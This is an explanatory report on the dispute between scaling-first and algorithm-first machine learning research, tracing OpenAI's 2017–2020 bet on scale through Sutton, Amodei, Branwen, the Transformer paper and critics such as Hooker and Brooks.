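# Scaling-first and algorithm-first research in machine learning, and OpenAI's bet on scale, 2017–2020

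## What the dispute is about, and how machine learning research was done before 2017

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A research group has a fixed budget of money, staff and computer time. It can spend that budget on many small trials of new methods, most of which can fail without great loss, or put nearly all of it into a single large run of a method that already works, with more data and a bigger model than anyone has tried before.

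In this report, algorithm-first research means looking for better methods and testing them on small budgets. Scaling-first research means taking a simple, general method and improving its results mainly with more computation, more data and larger models. Between 2017 and 2020 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, bet its money on scaling, which led to the language model GPT-3. At the time, most of the field was doing algorithm-first research.

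### What training involves

Most of the systems in this report are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train the network, a program feeds it a batch of examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The program then repeats this with the next batch, and it may go through the whole collection dozens of times. The examples are called the data. The architecture is the set of operations the network performs and how they connect.

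The loss is the average error of the model's predictions, so lower is better. For a language model, which predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, the loss over N words is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wordᵢ | the words before it)

where p is the probability the model gave to the word that in fact came next. Papers of the period usually reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 100 means the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among 100 equally likely words.

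Compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train or run a model. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), a survey of the compute behind well-known results, calculates the figure for training AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The network was trained on 1.2 million images, each used 90 times, and each prediction took about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps. Each step is two operations, and working out the corrections to the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction, which triples the total to roughly 4.7 × 10^17 operations. Such totals are usually given in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 operations, and AlexNet needed about 0.005 of one. Compute rises with the size of both the network and the dataset, because a bigger network does more arithmetic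 per example and a bigger dataset has more examples.

Pretraining is a first, general stage of training. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. An image network of the 2010s typically learned to classify about a million labelled photographs in the ImageNet collection. Researchers then adapt the pretrained network to a narrower task with much less data, a step called fine-tuning.

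### The usual paper, 2012–2017

A typical paper of these years proposed a change of method, tested it on a benchmark (a standard dataset with an agreed metric), and ended with a table showing slightly better results than earlier methods.

CIFAR-10 was one such benchmark, with 50,000 tiny training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which proposed a stripped-down image network, lists error rates of 9.38, 9.32, 9.22, 8.81 and 7.97 percent for five other methods and 7.25 percent for its own. The difference between 9.38 and 9.32 percent is six test pictures.

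Small improvements added up. Two years later, *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016) reported an error rate of 5.24 percent with a network of 1.0 million parameters. The earlier network, with 7.25 percent error, had about 1.3 million, so the gain came from a better design. But the paper's best result, 3.46 percent, came from a version with 25.6 million parameters, so a good part of the improvement came from size even in a paper about architecture.

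Research on language was much the same. Its standard test was the Penn Treebank, a body of newspaper text with about 930,000 words for training, which *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) described as relatively small but widely used. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014), a good example of this research, introduced a new way of applying dropout to the LSTM, an architecture that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its examples. Test perplexity fell from 114.5 to 78.4, a much bigger gain than most papers could show, and the best network trained in one day on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most neural network arithmetic. Without dropout, larger networks overfitted, meaning they learned the training text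 too closely to do well on new text. Part of the gain therefore came from making a larger network usable.

Even famous work normally used about this much computing power. By OpenAI's estimate, most leading results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs and between 0.001 and 0.1 petaflop/s-days. This was partly because few groups had the software to train on many GPUs at once. Even in 2014 to 2016, when large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs, splitting the data among more chips brought diminishing returns.

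### Why the field rewarded it

Machine learning researchers took up benchmarks as a remedy for grand claims about general intelligence, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes as having dominated the field's early days. In the late 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted what people now call the Common Task Framework, which turned attention to concrete problems with measurable results. Frequent scoring also let researchers see quickly whether a change had helped, and well-defined tasks made it easier for newcomers to join, as *More than Marketing?* (2024) recounts.

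People who lived through the change disagree about its effects. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered an earlier period of "patient money", when DARPA grants came without required deliverables. After the Penn Treebank appeared in 1993, one of them said, "the climb started". Some regretted that funders then dropped ideas that did not score well immediately, including neural networks. Others thought that measurement had freed the field from techniques that people liked for their elegance but that didn't work very well.

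By the 2010s researchers largely had to show that an algorithm was new and that it beat the best published score. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) found that on one popular benchmark for recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, the scores credited to older methods had been misleading for years because nobody had tuned those methods properly. The paper attributes this to the use of novelty as a key criterion in judging research, which means that good results with a well-known method bring little reward and are hard to publish. The Netflix Prize, a contest that ranked entrants by score, did not have this problem, because the surest way to climb the ranking was to work hard on existing methods.

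Reviewers would presumably have given little credit to a paper that only applied last year's method to ten times the data. A radically new method would probably have scored worse than mature ones at first. The sociologists Koch and Peterson, quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), conclude that "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". For a doctoral student with one GPU and a few years to build a publication record, a small modification that trained in a day was a sensible project. Koch and Peterson also think benchmarks favoured neural networks over rival approaches partly because scaling reliably raises a network's score. The field therefore measured progress in a way that suited scaling, even though it gave little credit for scaling as a contribution.

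### Earlier arguments for scale

A minority had argued for the other policy for years, mostly with evidence about data.

Banko and Brill, at Microsoft Research, wanted to build a better grammar checker. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they asked whether new learning techniques, cleverer features, or simply more data would help most in a fixed amount of time. Their test was choosing the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label the data. They trained four simple learning algorithms on up to one billion words, a thousand times the largest training set previously used for the problem, and tested them on a million words of the Wall Street Journal. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of words and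 had not levelled off at a billion.

*Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, is a bigger problem for papers that compare algorithms on a benchmark. It tested five algorithms and found that the worst one with about 20 million words beat the best one with a million. The ranking also changed as the data grew. A very simple memory-based learner was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Banko and Brill saw no reason to believe that comparisons made on a million words, the basis of many published papers, would hold at larger sizes. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on gwern.net, treats GPT-3 as a later example of the same change in ranking. Banko and Brill's evidence comes from one task with free labels, however, and most language-processing tasks then needed people to annotate the text by hand.

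*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira of Google, is an opinion piece with no experiment of its own. It argues that speech recognition and machine translation had succeeded, though they are harder than many other language tasks, because people transcribe and translate every day and so produce large numbers of examples. With that much data, it argues, simple models that mostly memorise short phrases beat elaborate ones trained on less. Google had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text in 2006. The article's best example is a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that filled holes in pictures with pieces of other pictures. The program did poorly with thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well with millions, with no change to the algorithm. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a broader version of the argument,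 about computation, in a 2019 essay.

Both sides can claim AlexNet as a precedent. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network of 60 million parameters on 1.2 million photographs, using two GPUs for five to six days. In that year's ImageNet contest, the right label was missing from their system's five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the pictures, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. (The winning entry averaged seven networks; a single one scored 18.2 percent.) The network was one of the largest of its kind, and they expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". But they also wrote that they could not have experimented with networks this large using traditional artificial neurons. Their neurons output max(0, x), which is zero for any negative input. In a smaller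 test, a network using them reached the same training error six times faster than one using traditional neurons. They also needed dropout to keep so large a network from overfitting.

GPUs became faster, but most datasets did not grow. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pointed out that networks had grown much deeper in five years while the largest public training set had stayed at about a million images. They had access to 300 million images inside Google, which had been labeled automatically, with about a fifth of the labels wrong. They deliberately used a standard architecture, a 101-layer ResNet, and pretrained it on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images. Scores on tests of finding and outlining objects rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase gave about the same improvement. On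 COCO, a benchmark for locating objects, pretraining on the full set raised the score from 34.3 to 36.7, or to 37.4 if training began from an ImageNet network.

The gain was real, but it took a lot of compute. The main run took two months on 50 GPUs and still covered less than half of the planned schedule. OpenAI estimated that a 30-day run on 60 GPUs of the same type used 5 petaflop/s-days, which implies about 8 for this one, well over a thousand times AlexNet's total. Sun and colleagues described the improvements as modest for exponential increases in data, but they thought their figures understated the benefit because they had not been able to search for the best training settings at that size. The extra images helped larger networks more, adding 3 points on COCO for a 152-layer network and 1.87 for a 50-layer one. An earlier study had found that scores stopped rising at 100 million images,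 which Sun and colleagues attributed mainly to its smaller networks.

### Where the two sides part

Few researchers follow either policy in pure form, and each side depends on the other's work. Sun and colleagues relied on the earlier invention of the ResNet. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture of GPT-3, used only 0.089 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's estimate, and the one that introduced Adam, now a standard procedure for adjusting parameters, used less than 0.0007. Conversely, people who designed new object detectors usually started with a network that someone had already pretrained on ImageNet. The labels therefore describe tendencies, and the disagreement is about where to spend the next dollar, which depends on four questions.

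- Can anyone tell in advance what a larger run will buy? When Banko and Brill first plotted accuracy for up to a million words, the curve looked as if more data would bring only minor gains, and that impression was wrong. A group about to spend its budget on one run wants better guidance than the look of a curve. Scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to a series of smaller runs, are an attempt to provide it.
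- Do findings at small compute hold at large compute? Algorithm-first research needs the answer to be yes most of the time, since it tests nearly everything small.
- How much of past progress came from compute, and how much from better algorithms? Krizhevsky and colleagues changed the method and the size together, so their error rate cannot say. Someone has to run old methods on new budgets, or new methods on old ones.
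- Are known methods enough, given sufficient scale, or does the field still have to invent some? Banko and Brill examined a sample of the mistakes that one algorithm still made after a billion words. In 57 percent of them the sentence contained a telling word that had never come up in training, and more text might have fixed that. In another 42 percent the neighbouring words did not settle the choice at all, and for those, they concluded, adding data would not help.

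## The case for scaling first

Banko and Brill thought more text would not fix about two-fifths of the errors they looked at. Advocates of scale in the years around GPT-3 expected much more from simple methods, for different reasons. Richard Sutton argued from the history of AI. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both at OpenAI, relied mainly on their own experiments. The essayist Gwern Branwen asked what a program would have to know to predict text well.

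### Sutton's argument from history

Sutton works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. His two-page essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019), starts from the fact that the price of computing has fallen exponentially for decades. He writes that most researchers nevertheless plan their work as if their available computation were constant. On that assumption, one of the only ways to get a better result is to build in human knowledge of the problem, such as rules about good chess positions. This works within the life of a project, but a few years later much more computation is available, and a method that can use it overtakes the one with the knowledge built in.

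Researchers could in principle build human knowledge into their programs and also develop methods that make use of more computation. But Sutton thinks that in practice time spent on one approach is time lost to the other, and people become attached to the one they have worked on. Built-in knowledge also complicates a program in ways that make extra computation less useful to it. A faster computer lets a chess program look further ahead, but it doesn't improve a hand-written rule about pawns.

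Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving however much computation they get. Search means trying many possible continuations and comparing where they lead. Learning means adjusting a program from data or experience, as in training a neural network. He argues that the historical pattern is likely to continue because what minds know about space, objects or other agents is "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He concludes that researchers should stop trying to write this knowledge down and should instead build in only the methods that can discover it.

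On this account, researchers had a sensible reason to build in knowledge. Compute is roughly constant within a single project, so the choice may well be right for them in the short term, but it sets back the field as a whole later.

Sutton's premise is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but OpenAI also bet on spending much more on it. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, or roughly 700,000 times AlexNet's total eight years earlier. If the price of computing had halved every two years, the same money would have bought only 16 times as much, so most of the increase must have come from bigger budgets. A laboratory that buys compute early gets results sooner but pays more per operation than one that waits.

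### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by evaluating about 200 million positions a second on custom-built chips. Sutton treats this as a victory for search over chess knowledge. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote notes on the essay as a self-described outsider, points out that Deep Blue also had a great deal of chess knowledge. It scored positions with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis of games its predecessors had lost. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn, if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers considered this feature critical in the second game of the match.

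Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid. He guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that a system that learned chess only by playing itself would have lost badly to it in 1997. Two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaZero did learn that way, with no hand-made features, and it soon played better than any human. Chess therefore supports Sutton over a span of twenty years, although a team that had discarded its chess knowledge in 1997 would probably have lost the match.

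Go supports Sutton's argument better. Researchers had put enormous effort into encoding human understanding of the game so that programs could search less, and Sutton judges that this effort proved irrelevant, or worse, once search and self-play reached a large enough scale. AlphaZero learned Go in the same way as chess, so its success owed little to special knowledge of either game. It did need a lot of compute. OpenAI estimated that training AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days. But unlike most practical tasks, Go lets a program generate as much training data as computer time allows by playing against itself, and every game ends with a clear winner.

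In the 1970s, DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others won with hidden Markov models, which use statistics to find the most likely words and need much more computation. Over the following decades, statistical methods took over language processing, and deep learning later improved speech recognition dramatically with even less built-in knowledge. This history fits Sutton's view of human knowledge well. It gives weaker support for scaling up an existing method, because researchers later replaced the winning method too.

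Early vision programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes, or hand-designed image features. Sutton writes that modern networks have discarded all this and use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution means applying the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. That idea is itself a substantial piece of human knowledge, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019), six days after Sutton's essay. Sutskever had made a similar point in an interview with Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, saying that convolutional networks echo the finding that neurons in the visual cortex each respond to a small part of the scene. Nielsen thought that networks without any image-specific ideas were still closer to stunts than to serious competitors. Even so, the field has moved further in Sutton's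 direction. In his essay, Branwen could already point to competitive image results from Transformers, which researchers had designed for text.

The four cases are good evidence that hand-built knowledge tends to lose its value as computation grows. They are much weaker evidence that a known method needs only more computation, because in every case someone also found a better method. Sutton partly concedes this when he writes that, besides the cheaper computing, "a means was found to put it to good use".

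He also chose fields in which his side had won. Nielsen's counterexample is factoring large integers, where human understanding has brought far more progress than faster computers have. Nielsen also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who considers some problems in particle physics nearly hopeless unless the network has the right symmetries built in. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind sensibly suggested to Nielsen that the lesson applies mostly where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Language looks like such a domain, because nobody has written down all the rules of English.

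### Sutskever on conviction

Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet and later a co-founder of OpenAI, told Beyer that if you train a very large and deep network on a lot of data, "you will almost necessarily succeed".

His reasoning started from the brain. Neurons are slow, yet people recognise objects in a fraction of a second. That leaves time for only a few sequential steps, with many neurons working in parallel at each one. A network of 10 or 15 layers should therefore be able to represent a good solution to a problem like vision, and finding that solution should then require only collecting the data and training the network.

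The argument does not show that training will find a good setting, even if one exists. Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015* quotes Sutskever as saying that no theorem shows why such simple training procedures should succeed, and that their success is an empirical fact. The argument also covered only perception. In the Beyer interview, Sutskever said that unsupervised learning, or learning without labelled answers, had not yet made a profound difference in any important application. GPT-3 was trained this way, by predicting the next word of raw text, so the 2015 argument did not extend to it.

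By May 2020, the month OpenAI announced GPT-3, Ilya Sutskever was explaining the whole rise of deep learning this way. "The ideas were all there", he told Lex Fridman in the podcast *Ilya Sutskever* (2020), but the field had lacked a lot of labelled data, a lot of compute, and the conviction that combining them with existing methods would work. Conviction mattered because large experiments are expensive. If nobody believes a big network will work, nobody pays for one, and the doubters never see the evidence that might change their minds.

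Sutskever said that neural networks had not been the best method for pretty much anything, and that it was "pretty rational" for those doubters to conclude that the networks had no traction. He also told Fridman that he expected many future breakthroughs not to require a huge amount of compute.

This is plausible as history but not much use as a guide to the next bet, because people can be just as sure of a method that fails, and interviewers rarely talk to those people afterwards. Sutskever later described scaling as what drove progress in a particular period. In Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), he said that it had produced much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and that things would now change a little. By late 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that the change had happened.

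### Amodei's "big blob of compute"

Amodei came to scaling through speech recognition. In the mid-2010s he joined Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese company Baidu, where his task was to build the best speech recogniser he could, with plenty of data and GPUs. In *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), he told Patel that this differed from a postdoc's job, which is to come up with an idea that seems clever and new. He said he began with the simplest experiments: adding layers, training for longer, and using more data with fewer repeats. He saw very consistent patterns in the results, and later saw the same patterns in the video game Dota and in robotics, which many people took for a counterexample because robot data are so scarce.

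He set out his view in a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he showed to only a few people and had not published as of 2023. In it, he argued that clever techniques matter little and that only about seven things matter much. He has since listed them from memory in two interviews, the one from 2023 and Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential* of 13 February 2026, but the lists differ.

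| Factor | 2023 interview | 2026 interview |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of compute | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Yes | Not listed |
| Quantity of data | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of data | Yes | Yes, including a broad range of it |
| Length of training | Not listed | Yes |
| Objective (what training rewards) | Yes | Yes, and it must be able to scale |
| Symmetries in the architecture | Yes | Not listed |
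| Numerical stability | Yes | Yes, as the last two items |

By 2023 he had also forgotten one item. The memo's date is also uncertain. In 2026 he said that he had held the hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1, which OpenAI released in June 2018, had just come out when he wrote the memo. In 2023 he could not remember whether the Transformer paper, from June 2017, had already appeared. He probably wrote the memo between June 2017 and June 2018, before Sutton's essay.

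Symmetries are the most interesting item because they make architecture a factor again. A convolutional network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture. An LSTM treats every step of a sequence the same way, but it cannot look back over the whole text, which Amodei considers a structural weakness that keeps the network from using its compute effectively. When Patel asked whether Amodei was giving inventions like the Transformer too little credit, Amodei said he thinks of them more as removing obstacles than as adding power.

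Once an invention has worked, anyone can describe it as the removal of an obstacle, and on that reading no algorithmic advance could ever count against the memo's hypothesis. Amodei did say, however, that if a much bigger model turned out no better and no change of architecture helped, he would count that against the hypothesis and conclude that next-word prediction was the wrong objective.

He was also less certain than the memo's title suggests. He told Patel in 2026 that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, he gave it about a 50 percent chance, which he thought was far higher than anyone else's estimate. In 2020, after GPT-3, he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning might be more efficient than continuing to enlarge the model. A 50 percent chance can still justify a large bet if the potential gain is big enough and few others are pursuing it.

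### Why predicting text might require understanding

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous writer Branwen, gives the fullest explanation of why a program that predicts text should become good at anything else. Branwen favours what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have found an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He attributes a weak scaling hypothesis to DeepMind, under which general intelligence needs several algorithms that people must still invent, piece by piece, before they can scale each one.

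He measures a model's error in bits per character. This is the usual loss with logarithms to base 2, counted per character and not per word, so an error of b bits is a perplexity of 2^b. A program that knows nothing about text starts at 8 bits, or 256 options. Branwen then describes roughly what a model has learned at each level:

- At about 5 bits it knows which letters are common.
- At 3 to 4 bits it can spell and punctuate, but the text is still gibberish.
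- Just below 3 bits it knows which words go together, so that "Washington" becomes likelier after "Jefferson".
- At about 2 bits it has some grammar, and its sentences begin to mean something.
- Between 1 and 2 bits it sounds human for a few sentences and then contradicts itself.
- People, by his estimate, reach about 0.7 bits. Claude Shannon's experiments of 1951 gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3.

Deeper knowledge lowers a language model's loss by smaller amounts. In Branwen's example, "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" incurs one bit of loss at that word, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Calling someone dead who was alive ten sentences earlier adds far less to the average loss, because such cases are rare. But once a model has learned spelling and grammar, most of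 its remaining loss comes from rare mistakes like these. To lower its loss further, it has to learn facts, such as what happens to ice cream in a freezer, and eventually to reason about them.

A larger model might memorise more text instead of learning general methods. Branwen argues that this stops being efficient when there is enough data. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so memorising works better on a small dataset. A dataset the size of the web contains too many sums to store, so the general method takes less space. If he is right, some abilities should appear only when both the model and its data are large.

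Amodei gave Patel a similar explanation in 2023, though he described it as hand-waving. He suggested that models learn common patterns first, such as parts of speech, and capture more of the rare ones with each tenfold increase in scale. Sutskever made the boldest version of the argument, also in a 2023 interview with Patel, when he said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it.

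Branwen set out his own doubts about the argument. Before GPT-3 it had always felt to him "too much like a magic trick". Many algorithms can in theory solve any problem, given a computer bigger than the universe. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, far larger networks, or a different architecture. A network might also keep learning surface facts forever and never learn to reason. He also knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear at the size they did.

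These doubts are mostly about quantity, which the argument doesn't address. It gives good reason to think that a perfect predictor would need to understand a great deal, but no estimate of the loss at which any particular ability appears or the resources needed to reach that loss. GPT-3 removed some of the worry, since its loss kept falling roughly as forecast. Text was not about to run out either. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* puts the indexed web at about 500 trillion words, while Amodei in 2023 put training sets at hundreds of billions to trillions.

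However, Branwen overstates GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2. He writes that GPT-3 halved the loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second uses natural logarithms. In the same units as GPT-3's, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter. Even then, the two losses were measured on different texts.

### Which method to scale

Sutton published his essay a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2 but did not mention language models. He praised learning by self-play and asked for agents that "can discover like we can", rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. A model trained on human writing arguably belongs to the second group, and Sutton has since criticized language models. A defender of GPT-3 can answer that it learned the rules of grammar by a general method, without anyone writing them in. Both readings fit the essay,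 so it cannot be cited as a clear endorsement of OpenAI's bet.

Nielsen objects that even a true law of history may give no practical guidance. Sutton says that methods which use computation are "ultimately" the most effective, and Nielsen asks whether that means in 5 years, 20 or 100. A laboratory has to choose a project now, and for the next five or ten years the best choice might be a hybrid like Deep Blue. Nielsen would treat the lesson as a rule of thumb and test it case by case.

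The lesson also does not specify what to scale. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that the industry has talked constantly about scaling since GPT-3, but what it scales has changed from parameters to data to reinforcement learning to the computation a model uses when it answers. A general method also does not have to use more compute. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* describes a study of reinforcement learning in which general techniques for stabilising training beat improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning. The article counts this as support for Sutton, but the winning techniques were changes of method, which is what algorithm-first researchers look for.

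Amodei's list and Branwen's requirement of a "scalable architecture" both narrow the choice of architecture, though they are easier to apply in hindsight. Amodei first saw the benefits of scale in recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, but later listed their difficulty using distant context as a defect. Branwen thinks recurrent networks would probably have worked anyway, at a higher cost. Before a big run, researchers can make a practical choice by training small models of each kind at several sizes and comparing how fast their losses fall as size increases, as Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did with LSTMs and Transformers in 2020.

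## The case for algorithms first

Algorithm-first researchers start from the point that scaling depends on earlier inventions. Kaplan and colleagues could compare LSTMs with Transformers because other people had already invented both. GPT-3 learned by backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized in 1986 and which calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error. It also relied on attention, residual connections and the Adam optimizer. AlexNet needed convolution, and OpenAI's Dota program needed PPO, a 2017 reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much a single update can change a program's behaviour.

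Most of these inventions took little compute. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network with fewer than 10,000 parameters to recognize handwritten postcode digits in three days on one workstation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention in 2014 with translation models that each took about five days to train on a single GPU.

Residual connections best show how scaling depends on algorithms. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang, Ren and Sun found that an ordinary 56-layer network did worse on CIFAR-10 than a 20-layer one, even on its training images. With residual connections, a 110-layer network did better than a 20-layer one. Before 2015, a group that bought compute to train a much deeper network could easily have ended up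 with a worse one.

Advocates of scale reply that inventions like this are rare, and that many of the field's clever techniques stop mattering at large scale. *The Scaling Hypothesis* points to plain fully connected networks, which do surprisingly well on many tasks once they are big enough, and to elaborate alternatives to the Adam optimizer, which lose their advantage as training batches grow. The inventions that lasted are also general methods, the kind Sutton wanted people to look for. This is a fair argument against writing chess knowledge into a program, but it gives no reason to stop looking for other general methods like the residual connection.

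### The Transformer in 2017

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which OpenAI later scaled, and reported how much compute it took to train. Its inventors wanted a better translation system. The leading systems used recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which need n steps, one after another, to read a sentence of n words. A GPU can do thousands of calculations at once, but a recurrent network can't start a step until the previous one finishes.

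The Transformer drops the recurrence and moves information between words by attention alone. For each word it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the word's query with every word's key to get a relevance score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. For a whole sentence at once, this is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

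where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. The division by √d is there because the product of two random lists of d numbers has a variance of d. With long keys the scores would become large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the corrections to the parameters would then shrink almost to nothing.

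Most of the other parts, including residual connections, dropout and Adam, came from earlier work. The table gives English-to-German results in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human translations. An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks.

| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts network | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 |
| Recurrent ensemble (Google's GNMT) | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10^20 |
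| Convolutional ensemble (ConvS2S) | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The base model trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs, about 0.04 petaflop/s-days, and beat ensembles that had used 23 and 55 times as much compute. The big model took three and a half days, or 0.27 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's figure for the same paper is 0.089, a third of that, probably because OpenAI assumed GPUs reach about a third of their peak speed.

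Model size also mattered. English to French had 36 million training sentence pairs, compared with 4.5 million for English to German. On that task the base model scored 38.1, below every rival with a listed score, and the big model scored 41.8, above all of them. A scaling advocate can add that the Transformer assumes less about language than the networks it replaced (it has to receive word order as an extra input), and that GPT-3 later used roughly 14,000 times the big model's compute. Still, the best English-to-German system of 2017 came from a new idea and one machine with eight GPUs, while existing methods with far more compute did worse.

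### Methods that suit the chips

Part of the Transformer's advantage came from the hardware. Another established way to compute attention had similar theoretical complexity. Vaswani and colleagues chose their method because it runs as matrix multiplication, for which programmers had already written very fast code.

Sara Hooker, then at Google Brain, named this kind of luck in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation by the 1980s, but deep networks took off only after 2010, when people began training them on GPUs, chips designed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores for a well-known system that learned to recognise cats. Hooker notes that a year later another group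 did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Capsule networks, which try to represent how the parts of an object fit together, are among the ideas that lost. They use operations that run poorly on GPUs, so few people could test them at a large scale.

If Hooker is right, the historical record is weaker evidence for scaling than it looks, since nobody knows how the less successful methods would have done on chips that suited them. A laboratory choosing this year's project still has to buy the chips on sale, so I think a method that runs fast on them is the better method for that project. This argument is less convincing over twenty years, because chipmakers design the next generation of chips around the methods that succeeded.

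### Cheap trials

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, enough for about 95,000 training runs of the base Transformer. One argument for putting algorithms first is that a field learns more by searching across many such runs than from a single large one.

Suppose for illustration that one idea in a hundred brings a real improvement. A group that runs 100 independent trials has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^100). If each trial costs ten times as much and the group runs only ten, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Researchers still choose architectures by trial and error. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) points out that they have no precise way to describe how two architectures differ except by testing them. Vaswani and colleagues published tests of 18 variants of their base model, which showed, for example,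 that using one set of attention weights per layer instead of eight lowered the BLEU score by 0.9, and that two ways of encoding word order worked equally well.

Cheap experiments are also easier for other people to repeat. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small Transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer GPU. Vakde wants to keep costs low so that anyone can work on the problem. In 2020, hardly anyone outside a few companies could have trained another GPT-3 to check OpenAI's results.

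The best objection is that small trials may not show what works at large scale. Banko and Brill had seen the ranking of methods change as data grew, and many published small gains later failed to replicate. Some abilities may not be visible in a small model. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests that GPT-2 was too small to learn how. If so, even thousands of runs at GPT-2's size would have missed this ability. The essay adds that it is easier to make something efficient after it exists. Small and large experiments therefore find different things, and the illustration above works only if improvements in small runs usually carry over to large ones.

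### Where the human effort goes

Brooks disagreed with Sutton, arguing that people who claim to have replaced human knowledge with computation have usually moved the human work elsewhere, which he called "sleight of hand". They still design the network and training regime for each problem, and they collect and label the data.

One of Brooks's examples is colour constancy, people's ability to see a surface as the same colour in different light. A vision network had mistaken a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks wrote that no human would do this, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had not learned from tens of millions of training images how pixel values relate to the real colour of an object. Brooks would count assembling a dataset to teach it this as building in knowledge, just as much as writing a colour-constancy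 stage by hand. He also objected to the money and electricity that large networks consume, and to special-purpose chips that lock in one network design. His own lesson was that researchers should count everything that goes into a solution, including human ingenuity.

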